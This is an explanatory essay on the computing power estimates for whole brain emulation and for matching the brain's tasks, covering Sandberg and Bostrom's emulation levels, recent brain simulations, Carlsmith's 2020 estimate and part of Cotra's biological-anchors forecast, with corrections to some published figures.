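# Whole brain emulation compute estimates and biological-anchor AI forecasts

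## Levels of brain emulation and the computing power each needs

Whole brain emulation is a proposed way of copying a particular brain into software. Researchers would scan the brain's parts and connections, then run a computer model of them that is accurate enough to behave as that brain does. Nobody has done this for a human or any other mammal. The computing power needed depends on how much biological detail the model must copy. Neuroscientists have not settled how much detail is necessary, so estimates for one human brain differ by a factor of a million billion or more.

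Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) have used these estimates to guess when computers might match people at mental work. Four different quantities are easy to confuse in these forecasts: the computing power needed to emulate a brain, the computing power sufficient to do the brain's tasks, the computing power needed to train an AI system, and the date such a system arrives. The evidence for each is different.

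### Basic terms

A neuron is a nerve cell that signals by firing brief electrical pulses, or spikes. Each spike runs along the cell's output fibre to its synapses, the junctions where the spike makes other neurons more or less likely to fire. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, put the human brain at about 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion synapses. Neurons in human cortex often average 0.5 to 4 spikes a second, though some fire much faster during a task.

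A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition, on two floating point numbers (numbers in a form like scientific notation). Computing power is usually measured in FLOP/s, the number of these operations performed per second. Run-time compute is the rate in FLOP/s needed to run a finished system, and training compute is the total number of FLOP needed to produce it. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, cites an image classifier that needs about 1e10 FLOP to label a picture and took about 1e19 FLOP to train, where 1e10 means a 1 followed by ten zeros. An emulation needs no training in this sense, since the brain it copies has already done the learning. But researchers still have to fit the model to experimental data, and Zanichelli and colleagues found the compute required for fitting too variable to estimate.

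In *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap for the field, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) use "simulation" for a model that reproduces a system's outputs, and "emulation" for one that also goes through the same internal steps. They describe a brain as having a state x that changes by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), where I is the input. A model simulates the brain if its outputs stay within some tolerance of the brain's, and emulates it if the model's own rule is the same as f, apart from how the states are labelled. Brains are noisy and probably chaotic, so no model would track one exactly for long, and Sandberg and Bostrom suggest accepting errors smaller than the brain's own noise.

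Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it would probably make one up. An emulation would have the memory, or report that there was none. A system that does a brain's tasks may need far less computing power than a copy of the brain. Carlsmith finds 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s plausible for the tasks alone, and the futurist Ray Kurzweil also gave a separate, higher estimate for copying a personality.

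### The roadmap's levels

The roadmap grew out of a two-day workshop that the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford held in May 2007. One participant, John Fiala, proposed eleven levels of detail, which Sandberg and Bostrom adapted. The levels run from functional modules of the mind at level 1 to quantum physics at level 11. The scheme depends on what they call scale separation, the assumption that at some level, finer detail stops affecting what happens above it. Computers have this property, since a program can emulate an old machine by tracking its bits and ignoring the currents in its transistors, but turbulent fluids do not. If brains also lack it, whole brain emulation is infeasible.

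For each level the estimate is a product of three numbers:

run-time compute (FLOP/s) = entities × FLOP per entity per time-step × time-steps per second

An entity is anything the model represents at that level, such as a connection or the concentration of one chemical in one place. A time-step is the interval at which the program updates its variables, whether or not anything has happened. The table lists the main levels for a human brain, with Sandberg and Bostrom's published figures.

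| Level | What the model tracks | Entities | FLOP per entity | Steps per second | FLOP/s | Memory (terabytes) | Earliest year, $1 million machine (supercomputer / commodity trend) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Population model | Average activity of groups of neurons | 1e13 connections | 1 | 100 | 1e15 | 50 | 2008 / 2023 |
| 4. Spiking network | Single neurons, their spikes and changing synapses | 1e15 connections | 10 | 1,000 | 1e18 | 8,000 | 2019 / 2042 |
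| 5. Electrophysiology | Voltages, currents and ion channels along each neuron | 1e15 compartments, 10 variables each | 1,000 "per ms" | 10,000 | 1e22 | 10,000 | 2033 / 2068 |
| 6. Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolites | 1e18 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1e25 | 1e6 | 2044 / 2087 |
| 7. Proteome | Protein concentrations and gene expression | 1e19 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1e26 | 1e7 | 2048 / 2093 |
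| 10. Single molecules | Position and motion of every molecule | 1e25 | 1,000 | 1e15 | 1e43 | 3.1e14 | 2111 / 2201 |

The population model does not represent individual spikes. A spiking network does, but it treats each neuron as a single point. The electrophysiology level divides each neuron into compartments, which are short stretches of its branches with their own voltage, and tracks the ion channels (pores that let charged atoms through the membrane) that shape each pulse. The metabolome level adds the chemistry that changes how a circuit responds, and the proteome level adds the proteins and gene activity on which lasting memories partly depend. More detailed models also need shorter time-steps. Spike timing seems to matter down to about a millisecond, which requires about 1,000 steps a second. Ion channels open in about a tenth of a millisecond, so simulating them requires even shorter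 steps.

In the spiking row, multiplying 1e15 connections by 10 FLOP and 1,000 steps per second gives 1e19 FLOP/s, ten times the printed 1e18.

The electrophysiology row has a muddled unit. It lists 1,000 FLOP "per ms per compartment" and, in the next column, 10,000 steps per second, or ten per millisecond. A per-millisecond figure already covers all ten steps, so the total should be 1e15 compartments × 1,000 FLOP × 1,000 milliseconds, which is 1e21. The printed 1e22 is right only if each step takes 1,000 FLOP. The lower figure seems more likely, because the 1,000 probably derives from the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, the 1952 description of a spike, which Sandberg and Bostrom elsewhere estimate at 1,200 FLOP per millisecond. In an appendix they multiply 1e15 compartments by the same 1,200, leave out the thousand milliseconds in a second, and get 1.2e18 FLOP/s for much the same model.

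Errors of this size matter little for the roadmap's purpose. The roadmap gives order-of-magnitude estimates, calls them "quite debatable", and estimates that a factor of ten moves a predicted date by about five years. The errors matter more when someone quotes a single number from the table as the computing power an emulation needs.

The time-steps are a larger source of uncertainty. The estimate in the spiking row assumes that every connection is updated 1,000 times a second, although a typical synapse may carry only about one spike in that time. A program that updated a synapse only when a spike passed through it would do roughly a thousandth as many updates. Zanichelli and colleagues expect such event-driven programs to reduce the computation by a few orders of magnitude. Sandberg and Bostrom were less hopeful, because a neuron with 10,000 synapses, each carrying one spike a second, receives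 a spike every tenth of a millisecond on average and so is almost never idle. Both views can be right, because most of a neuron's synapses are idle even while the neuron is active. The saving depends on whether a program can safely skip updating a synapse between spikes.

### Which level is enough

At the 2007 workshop, the organisers informally polled participants on which level an emulation would need, and the consensus was levels 4 to 6. Two participants were more optimistic about more abstract models, and two thought that elements of levels 8 and 9 might be necessary, at least at first. The printed figures for levels 4 to 6 range from 1e18 to 1e25 FLOP/s, a factor of ten million.

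The poll is weak evidence. Sandberg and Bostrom don't report the wording of the question or a tally of the answers, and they thank only thirteen participants by name, including an economist and several philosophers. People who accept an invitation to plan brain emulation are also more likely than most neuroscientists to think it practical, which may bias their answers towards levels that a computer could reach.

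The biological evidence is mixed on how much detail an emulation needs. Branches of a single neuron can combine their inputs in nonlinear ways, almost like small networks, and a point neuron leaves that out. But a simplified neuron model by Eugene Izhikevich needs 13 FLOP per millisecond, about a hundredth of what the Hodgkin-Huxley model needs, and in Izhikevich's comparison it could reproduce 21 features of real firing patterns, while Hodgkin-Huxley could reproduce 19. That comparison leaves out branches and synapses, so it doesn't settle how much detail is needed. Zanichelli and colleagues still list the necessary level of detail as a central unresolved question.

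### Why each level has two dates

The dates in the table are estimates of when $1 million might buy a fast enough machine. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed that past trends in computer prices would continue, and the dates don't account for whether anyone can scan a brain or interpret the scan. Supercomputers had been improving tenfold per dollar every 3.7 years, because their builders were adding processors as well as speeding them up, while commodity computers took 6.4 years for the same gain. The gap between the two dates therefore grows with the computing power required, from 15 years for the population model to 35 for electrophysiology. A project with $1 billion could subtract 11.1 years from the supercomputer date or 19.1 from the commodity date.

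The supercomputer dates look too early even by the roadmap's own price formula. They start from Roadrunner, which passed 1e15 FLOP/s in 2008 but cost about $100 million rather than $1 million. Under the formula, which is in the roadmap's appendix, $1 million would buy 1e18 FLOP/s in about 2026 instead of 2019, and the corrected 1e19 in about 2030.

Later prices support this. By Carlsmith's figures, a V100 chip in 2020 delivered about 1e14 FLOP/s for around $10,000, so $1 million bought roughly 1e16 FLOP/s, a hundredth of the table's projection for 2019. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, at about 4e17 FLOP/s for $1 billion, cost more per FLOP/s than the V100 and was close to the slower commodity trend.

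### Present hardware, and the memory problem

Zanichelli and colleagues list the El Capitan supercomputer at 1.74e18 FLOP/s and the 100,000-chip version of xAI's Colossus cluster at a theoretical 1e20 FLOP/s, though the Colossus figure is for the less precise 16-bit arithmetic common in AI. El Capitan exceeds the printed figure for a spiking network, and Colossus exceeds the corrected one. Emulation at the electrophysiology level, at 1e22 FLOP/s, would take about a hundred Colossus clusters. Zanichelli and colleagues' own estimate for a moderately detailed human emulation is much lower, within the capacity of one large cluster, mainly because they give each neuron five compartments, compared with about ten thousand in the roadmap.

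El Capitan has enough FLOP/s to run a spiking network, but its fast memory holds only about 5,400 terabytes, and the roadmap estimates that the network needs 8,000. Memory has grown much more slowly than processing power. El Capitan has some 42,400 times the processing power of Japan's Earth Simulator of 2004 but only 540 times its memory. Peak FLOP/s has roughly tripled every two years, while memory bandwidth has grown 1.6-fold and the bandwidth of links between chips 1.4-fold. This slower growth in bandwidth especially affects brain models, because each neuron sends its spikes to thousands of others that may be on different chips. For mammal-sized models, Zanichelli and colleagues now rank memory capacity and the links between chips ahead of raw processing power as the main hardware bottleneck.

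In 2005, Izhikevich simulated a model of 1e11 neurons and 1e15 synapses on a cluster of 27 processors. The cluster could not store all the synapses, so the program regenerated the connections whenever it needed them. Simulating one second of activity took 50 days. This method cannot emulate a particular brain because it generates connections by formula instead of storing that brain's actual wiring.

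### The largest brain simulations

Recent simulations reach impressive sizes. The table draws on Zanichelli and colleagues for all but the mouse.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Model type | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly, whole brain (2024) | 127,400 | over 50 million | Point neurons | Not given; insect-scale models fit on one graphics chip |
| Mouse, whole cortex (2025) | about 9 million | 26 billion | Many compartments per neuron | At most 32 times slower than real time |
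| Human-scale cerebellum (2021) | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | Point neurons | 578 times slower |
| Human-scale whole brain (2024) | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Point neurons | 65 to 119 times slower |

The mouse model belongs at the electrophysiology level. *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025), from the University of Electro-Communications, says that the model covers 86 connected brain regions and ran on Fugaku. The news site GeekWire reported the speed and the hundreds of compartments per neuron. The developers of the simulator Neulite call this type of neuron perisomatic, meaning that the active ion channels sit around the cell body and the branches conduct passively. So even this model omits some of the computation that branches may do.

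If the mouse simulation used all of Fugaku's 4e17 FLOP/s, running it in real time would take about 1.3e19 FLOP/s. A human brain has nearly ten thousand times as many neurons as the model, so simulating one the same way would take roughly 1e23 FLOP/s, somewhat above the roadmap's estimate for the electrophysiology level. The computation needed is probably less than this, because machines rarely run at their peak rating.

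The human-scale simulations have the right number of neurons but reproduce little else about a person's brain. Lu and colleagues ran their whole-brain model on 14,012 graphics chips and assigned its connections using probabilities derived from scans that divide the brain into three-millimetre cubes. Its synapse count is about a twentieth of the roadmap's. They tuned the model until its activity resembled brain-scan data, with a correlation of 0.75 across the cortex, but many different wirings could match the data at that resolution.

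The fly model is far smaller and a better guide to what emulation requires. Shiu and colleagues took its wiring from a synapse-by-synapse map of an adult fly's brain and fitted only one free parameter, the overall strength of a synapse. The model then got 91% of 164 experimental predictions right, mostly about feeding and grooming. This is good evidence that wiring plus very simple neurons can predict much of what some circuits do, but it does not show that they suffice for a whole brain. The model's neurons are silent until stimulated, and it leaves out direct electrical links between cells and most chemical modulation.

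### The worm that computers can already afford

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* would have been emulated long ago if computing power were the only obstacle. At the roadmap's electrophysiology rate, which works out to 1e11 FLOP/s per neuron, emulating its roughly 300 neurons would take 3e13 FLOP/s, less than a $10,000 chip could supply in 2020. White and colleagues published the worm's wiring diagram in 1986 after fifteen years' work, showing roughly 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 direct electrical links. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom saw no obstacle to attempting an invertebrate emulation immediately.

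Results since then have been modest. OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, has produced a simulated worm that crawls but does not yet learn or navigate by chemicals and temperature as real worms do. BAAIWorm, from 2024, models 136 of the worm's neurons in fine detail, connects them to a simulated body and surroundings, and reproduces the zigzag path a worm takes towards a chemical that attracts it.

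The wiring diagram shows which of the worm's cells connect, but modellers have far fewer measurements of how strongly they connect or how each cell responds. Recordings exist for only a small subset of the worm's ion channels, so OpenWorm's developers borrow values from other species. Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons one at a time with light and measured the effect across 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from what the wiring predicted, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act at a distance from any synapse. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no worm simulation yet includes neuropeptides, the molecules behind much of this long-range signalling. Modellers also have no single worm to copy, because up to half of the synaptic connections can differ between two animals of the same age.

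There is still no convincing digital worm, so sceptics doubt that larger brains can be emulated. The lead researcher of the State of Brain Emulation Report (2025) replies in an essay on the report's website that the field now has reconstructed insect brains and much richer data than when the early projects began. The worm may also be unusually difficult to emulate, because many of its neurons use graded voltages instead of spikes and it relies heavily on signals outside its synapses. These difficulties may not fully apply to mammals. But mammals are harder to measure, because light scatters in a large brain and no foreseeable method can record all of its neurons at once. Such measurements are within reach in the worm. Haspel and colleagues proposed in 2023 to work out the input and output of each of its neurons by systematic stimulation, which they expect to take thousands of hours of experiments.

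## Carlsmith's estimate of the computing power that matches a brain

AI forecasters mostly want to know when machines could do a brain's work, whether or not they copy the brain. In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate how much computing power that would take. Open Philanthropy wanted the figure for its work on when advanced AI might arrive, including a forecast by Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra. Carlsmith trained in philosophy, not neuroscience, and consulted more than 30 experts. They were not a representative sample, and he suspects his way of finding them favoured people sympathetic to low estimates.

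### What the estimate measures

Carlsmith estimates how many FLOP/s would be enough, given the right software, to do any cognitive task a human brain can do. A task means producing the right outputs from given inputs, such as reading a description of a hard software problem and writing code that solves it within an hour. He does not address whether the machine would be conscious or would be the same person as a particular human. He assumes the machine has enough memory and fast enough connections to keep its processors busy.

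Carlsmith explains the aim with an analogy. Suppose you want to build a brick bridge over a river, and the only bridge you know of is an old one nearby. If the old bridge contains 100,000 bricks, 100,000 bricks are enough. A cleverer builder might need far fewer, but counting the old bricks won't tell you how many fewer. If the old bridge is steel, you can still try to work out how many bricks could replace the steel. But it makes little sense to ask how many bricks are "equivalent" to a steel bridge without specifying in what respect they should be equivalent.

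A successful estimate gives an amount of computing power sufficient to do the brain's tasks, but the minimum could be much lower. The brain's "equivalent" in FLOP/s could also refer to several very different numbers: the fewest FLOP/s that would do the brain's tasks, the FLOP/s of a program that does them in a brain-like way, or the FLOP/s of the first such program that engineers manage to build.

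### Where the emulation roadmap comes in

Carlsmith gives most weight to what he calls the mechanistic method, which estimates the computing power needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to do the brain's tasks. His literature review includes Sandberg and Bostrom's table of emulation levels, and their 1e43 FLOP/s for tracking single molecules is the highest estimate there. He cites the table again as an example of counting computation for every time-step, and he treats the 2007 workshop poll as one piece of expert opinion. He doesn't pick a row from the table, although the mechanistic method sounds similar to doing so, and he uses none of the roadmap's totals in his own range.

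Carlsmith starts instead from signals between cells. What happens inside a cell affects the brain's performance only by changing the signals the cell sends out. A model that gets each cell's signals right can therefore leave out most of the cell's chemistry.

Carlsmith's argument has two premises. The first is that ordinary signalling between neurons, together with learning, takes between 1e13 and 1e17 FLOP/s. The second is that the brain's other signalling adds little to this total.

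### Adding up the cost

The basic event is a spike through synapse, the arrival of one spike at one synapse. The cost of these events is:

FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike through synapse

The product ranges from 1e13 FLOP/s (1e14 × 0.1 × 1) to 1e17 FLOP/s (1e15 × 1 × 100).

The range for synapses is the same as the one Zanichelli and colleagues gave in 2025. The firing rates are lower than in many older estimates, some of which assumed 100 spikes a second. Carlsmith bases them mainly on the brain's energy supply. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that cortical neurons could sustain an average of only 0.16 spikes a second, and that 1.8 a second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Zanichelli and colleagues' figure for human cortex, 0.5 to 4 spikes a second, is harder to reconcile with that limit. Using it would move the compute range to between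 5e13 and 4e17, a small change on this scale.

The low figure of 1 FLOP per event comes from the simplest model of a synapse, in which a spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by a set amount. A computer can represent this as one addition. The high figure of 100 leaves room for more complex synapse behavior. Rahul Sarpeshkar, for instance, allows 40 FLOP for modeling how a synapse's effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds.

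A model must also work out when each neuron fires. Carlsmith costs this for 1e11 neurons, using models of increasing realism.

| Neuron model | FLOP per time-step | Time-step | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for the brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, the simple unit common in artificial networks, which passes on positive totals and turns negative ones into zero | 1 | 10 ms | 100 | 1e13 |
| Izhikevich model | 13 | 1 ms | 13,000 | about 1e15 |
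| Hodgkin-Huxley model, one compartment | 120 | 0.1 ms | 1.2 million | about 1e17 |

Carlsmith regards the Izhikevich model as a decent default and Hodgkin-Huxley as more than the brain's tasks need, so he estimates that firing decisions also take between 1e13 and 1e17. His estimate for learning has much the same upper limit. Adding the three would triple the total, but he ignores this because the inputs are so rough.

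### Counting spikes or counting time-steps

Firing decisions take as much computing power as synapses in Carlsmith's estimate, even though there are thousands of synapses for every neuron. This is because he counts operations for a neuron at every time-step but for a synapse only when a spike arrives.

This choice also explains most of the gap between his range and the roadmap's spiking network, which needs 1e19 FLOP/s once the arithmetic is corrected. The middle of Carlsmith's range, on a logarithmic scale, is 1e15 FLOP/s, which is 10,000 times lower. Both figures allow about 10 FLOP per synaptic update. The roadmap's network has about three times as many synapses as the middle of Carlsmith's range. The other factor of about 3,000 comes from how often synapses are updated. The roadmap's network updates each synapse 1,000 times a second, while Carlsmith's middle figure is based on a spike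 arriving about once every three seconds.

For a synapse of fixed strength, counting computation only when spikes arrive seems safe. Even an effect that fades gradually may not need updating between spikes, since a program can often calculate how far it has faded when the next spike arrives. In 2009, Ananthanarayanan and colleagues built a large cortical simulation that updated neurons at every time-step but synapses only when spikes arrived. Ordinary chips would still do some of the unnecessary computation by multiplying many zeros, but Carlsmith reasonably treats that as an engineering problem.

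The saving disappears if a synapse has internal variables that keep changing and the program must update them at every time step. At 1 FLOP per synapse per millisecond, the program would need at least 1e17 to 1e18 FLOP/s, and shorter time steps would require more. Some neurons in the owl's auditory system respond to timing differences of less than ten microseconds. Carlsmith acknowledges that his choice is "doing a lot of work". It looks sound for spikes crossing a fixed synapse, but less secure for learning and for what happens inside a neuron's branches.

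### How much one neuron computes

Carlsmith's largest uncertainty about the computing power needed for firing decisions is how much computation happens in the dendrites, the branches where a neuron receives most of its inputs.

The most striking evidence that simulating a neuron takes a lot of computing power comes from a 2020 preprint by Beniaguev and colleagues, which Carlsmith used. They took a detailed computer model of one kind of cortical neuron, a layer 5 pyramidal cell, fed it random synaptic inputs, and trained artificial neural networks to predict its output millisecond by millisecond. They needed a network of seven layers with 128 channels each to get a good fit. This network predicted spikes very accurately and accounted for 94.6% of the variation in the cell body's voltage. When they removed the currents from NMDA receptors, whose channels open fully only if the membrane is already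 excited, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

Carlsmith calculates that the first layer of the large network does 5.7 million multiply-and-add steps per millisecond and the other six layers together do 3.4 million. Each step is two FLOP, so one neuron needs about 2e10 FLOP/s and 1e11 neurons need 2e21 FLOP/s, which is 20,000 times the top of his range. Counting computation only when a spike arrives would not lower this estimate much. It could remove nearly all the work of the first layer, which reads the synapses, but the other six layers would still leave more than a third of the original total.

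Carlsmith gives this result limited weight. Beniaguev and colleagues thought a smaller network might be enough, and they set a demanding standard by predicting individual spikes and exact voltages. The network's size is also a poor measure of what the neuron achieves. A hurricane, for example, can't do everything a supercomputer can, even though predicting it may take one.

Other models of pyramidal cells needed far less computation. When Ujfalussy and colleagues (2018) used inputs resembling those in a living brain, a model with a single nonlinear step for all the dendrites predicted the cell's voltage with over 90% accuracy. The contrast suggests that the computation needed depends heavily on which inputs the cell receives and how exact the prediction must be. Both groups were imitating computer models of neurons, though, which may themselves be incomplete. Direct measurement can't yet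 settle the matter. Carlsmith (2020) noted in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* that researchers could not reliably measure how a neuron turns inputs into outputs while an animal is behaving.

Dario Amodei, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy, offered a more general reason to expect the compute requirement to be modest. Dendrites form a tree, so each input follows one route to the cell body, and the number of places where inputs can combine is limited. If a nonlinear step takes 10 FLOP, adding up a neuron's 1,000 inputs and applying one such step takes 1,010 FLOP. If the inputs are instead divided among ten branches, each with its own nonlinear step, and the results are combined the same way at the cell body, the total rises only to 1,120 FLOP. Even with as many branches as inputs, the total would rise about elevenfold.

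But this comparison counts every input at every time-step, which Carlsmith's main estimate does not. At one spike per synapse per second, only about one of those 1,000 inputs is active in any millisecond. The synapses then take 1 FLOP per millisecond, while updating a hundred branches every millisecond would take 1,000. For the whole brain, a hundred branches per neuron would take 1e17 FLOP/s, which is just within Carlsmith's range, and a thousand would take 1e18. So the tree argument makes 2e21 look unlikely, but it doesn't keep the total below 1e17 unless the number of branches that matter is fairly small. Several of the experts Carlsmith consulted thought that number was fairly small.

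The Beniaguev study appeared in *Neuron* in 2021, and more recent authors still rely on it. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2025) puts the required network at five to eight hidden layers, and *Quantum error correction and biological error correction* (2026) puts it at five. Both repeat that one layer is enough without the NMDA effects. Because both describe the same result, they don't add independent evidence for the higher compute estimate.

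The 2026 paper also cites work by Aizenbud and colleagues showing that a single neuron can solve XOR, the problem of responding when exactly one of two inputs is on. A unit that only sums its inputs and applies a threshold can't do this, so the result is evidence against the simplest neuron models. But an artificial network of a few units can also solve XOR, so the result doesn't support an estimate anywhere near 2e10 FLOP/s. The 2026 paper notes that modellers still get useful results by treating neurons as simple on-off units.

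### The cost of learning

A brain also changes as it works, and a computer would have to match its ability to learn new skills. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP per spike through a synapse for this. Simple rules that strengthen or weaken a synapse based on the activity on either side take perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. Gradient descent, the standard way of training artificial networks, roughly doubles the computation needed to run a network. A more elaborate model by Benna and Fusi gives each synapse several variables that change at different speeds, so that new memories don't overwrite old ones. Carlsmith very loosely estimates that this model takes 2 to 30 times as much computation as a network with one variable per synapse.

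He adds that many of the physical changes are slow. In one study of adult mice, only 3% to 5% of dendritic spines, the small bumps where many synapses sit, disappeared and formed over two weeks. Lennie estimates that ordinary signalling uses over half of the cortex's energy, so if computation roughly follows energy use, learning should take less computation than signalling.

None of this is strong evidence. A synapse that changes once an hour might still need constant calculation to work out when to change, and energy use is a poor guide to how hard a process is to simulate. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested that the brain may adjust its ion channels as well as its synapses, and there are far more channels. Neuroscientists have no agreed model of how the brain learns, so the 100 FLOP allowance is mostly a judgement that known models would need no more than that. Carlsmith reasonably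 argues that ignorance alone isn't a reason to expect a larger number, but it doesn't support the 100 FLOP figure either.

### Glia and other signals

Neurons also communicate through slower chemicals, direct electrical links and electric fields, and they share the brain with about as many other cells, including glia. Carlsmith accepts that some of these matter a great deal, and claims only that including them would take little computing power.

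There is a fairly good case that including neuropeptides, which the worm simulations leave out, would take little extra computing power. A nerve ending may need several hundred spikes to release one packet of them, and they drift slowly and act on whole groups of cells. A model that leaves them out could still fail completely.

Glia are harder to dismiss, because in zebrafish, star-shaped glia called astrocytes track whether the animal's actions are failing and help it change its behaviour. If a glial cell took as much computation to model as a neuron, including all glia would roughly double the total, which hardly matters in a range this wide. But a single human astrocyte may influence about two million synapses, so modelling a glial cell could take more computation than modelling a neuron. Carlsmith's best evidence against this is that a non-neuronal cell uses only about 3% as much energy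 as a neuron.

The direct electrical links are the biggest problem for his method of counting. They pass current continuously, so a simulation may have to update them at every time-step, a thousand times as often as an ordinary synapse that receives one spike a second. Unless they are about a thousand times rarer than ordinary synapses, they would account for most of the updates. Carlsmith reports that they are thought to be less common, but he has no count showing they are that rare. He relies mainly on neuroscientists' view that they play a minor part.

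### Why the range might be too high

Counting a machine's parts can also greatly overstate what it computes. Carlsmith applies his own method to the V100, a graphics chip, which has about 2e10 transistors and runs at about 1e9 cycles a second. Allowing 1 FLOP per transistor per cycle gives 2e19 FLOP/s. The chip delivers about 1e14, so somebody who didn't know how it worked would have overestimated its capacity by a factor of about 200,000.

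Counting synapses could be misleading in the same way. Neurons are noisy, and the brain may use many of them to represent one quantity that a computer could store as a single number. Wärnberg and Kumar (2017) report that the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons can be described with about ten variables. A model that could work with those variables directly might need much less than 1e13 FLOP/s.

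The factor of 200,000 can't be applied to the brain, because nobody knows whether a synapse is more like a transistor or one of the chip's arithmetic units. The example also assumes that a model of the transistors would work. With the brain, modellers could choose the wrong parts and end up with a system that needs little compute but can't do the tasks. Carlsmith is more persuaded by the arguments that less compute would be enough than by the arguments that more is needed.

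### The other methods and his conclusion

Carlsmith checks the result in three other ways. The functional method takes an artificial system that does the same job as one part of the brain and scales up its computing power to the whole brain. Networks that predict the retina's output give 1e16 to 1e20 FLOP/s, far above Hans Moravec's older retina estimate, while image classifiers compared with the visual cortex give 1e13 to 3e17. The limit method starts from the brain's energy use of about 20 watts. Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, so the brain can erase at most 7e21 bits a second. This limits the FLOP/s needed only if a computer can replace each erasure with one FLOP. Many of the experts Carlsmith asked thought this likely, but physics doesn't guarantee it. The communication method compares how quickly brains and computers move information around. It gives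 1e14 FLOP/s or less on one comparison and 1e16 to 3e17 on another, and Carlsmith hardly relies on it.

Carlsmith concludes that 1e15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. He puts the chance that more than 1e21 FLOP/s is required at under 10%. These are his personal probabilities, and they allow a substantial chance that the requirement is above his main range. The second implies that he thinks the Beniaguev network is unlikely to be a good guide to what the brain's tasks need, since scaling that network up to the whole brain would take 2e21 FLOP/s.

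## Cotra's forecast from biological anchors

Carlsmith's figure is for run-time compute only. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI (TAI) and when a developer could afford that much. Transformative AI is AI with an effect on the world comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution.

Nobody had trained such a system, so Cotra chose six reference points from biology, or biological anchors, such as the computation a person's brain does while they grow up, and gave each a probability. The resulting estimates all assume the algorithms of 2020, and a later step allows for better algorithms.

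### From a brain to a trained model

Cotra takes 1e15 FLOP/s as her central figure for the human brain and assumes that a transformative model would need about ten times as much, or 1e16 FLOP per "subjective second". A subjective second is the time a model takes to process what a person would process in one second, which for text is three or four words. The factor of ten reflects her judgement that engineers' designs are usually less efficient than nature's. Paul Christiano, one of her advisers, had briefly compared the two and found that human technologies tend to use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy as their natural counterparts. Cotra's distribution for the model's size relative to the brain's has about a factor of 1,000 of uncertainty on either side.

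Cotra next estimates the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Based on the networks of 2020, she assumes about 30 FLOP per parameter per subjective second. That gives 3e14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

Larger networks need more training examples, so her formula is:

training compute = F × H × (K × P^α)

F is the model's FLOP per subjective second, P is its number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of training examples. H is the effective horizon length, the subjective time each example takes. In one worked example, Cotra uses K = 1,700 and α = 0.8. With 3e14 parameters, those values give about 6.5e14 examples, or about two per parameter. If F is 1e16 and each example lasts 32 seconds, training takes 1e16 × 32 × 6.5e14, or about 2e32 FLOP. Cotra's published median for this case is about 1e31, which she got by combining wide distributions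 for the inputs instead of multiplying single values.

### Horizon length

The effective horizon length is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. A model that predicts text gets feedback on every word, so its horizon is about a second. A model learning to run a company might get no feedback on a decision for years. Lengthening the horizon from one second to 32 years multiplies the training compute by a billion, and Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty.

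Her case for a long horizon starts from how slowly networks learn. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was trained on text that would take a person about 3,000 years to read, and it was still much less useful than a person in almost any job. Cotra thought a transformative model would have to pick up new skills about as efficiently as people do. She thought researchers were unlikely to design such a learning method by hand, so they would have to train models on the task of learning itself. Evolution seems to have produced human learning ability that way, with feedback about once a generation.

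The horizon could be shorter for several reasons. People can reward behaviour that looks promising without waiting for the outcome, and a model can build a long plan out of short reasoning steps. Skills learned on short tasks may also carry over to long ones. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota played strongly with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts about twenty. Some researchers told Cotra that learning to predict what comes next might account for most of the training compute.

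### The six anchors

| Anchor | How Cotra calculates training compute | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Brain FLOP/s × 1e9 seconds, then × about 1,000 | 1e28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Formula above, with H from 1 second to 17 minutes | 1e31 | 20% |
| Genome | Same formula, with P = 7.5e8 and H from 1 to 32 years | 3e33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Formula above, with H from 17 minutes to 12 days | 3e34 | 30% |
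| Neural network, long horizon | Formula above, with H from 12 days to 32 years | 1e38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 1e21 animals × 1e4 FLOP/s each × 1e16 seconds | 1e41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low.

The lifetime anchor assumes that a machine could learn about as efficiently as a child. A person takes roughly a billion seconds, or 32 years, to reach peak productivity, and 1e15 FLOP/s × 1e9 seconds is 1e24 FLOP. Cotra multiplies this by about 1,000, to 1e27 FLOP, partly because networks need far more data than people and partly because babies may be born with useful expectations about faces, objects and language. She then rules out anything below 1e23 FLOP, the compute used to train DeepMind's StarCraft player AlphaStar. She also lowers the probability of values between 1e23 and 1e27, reasoning that if so little compute were enough, some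 company would probably have succeeded already. These changes raise the median to 1e28 FLOP. They also remove about 30% of the anchor's original probability, which is one reason for its low weight.

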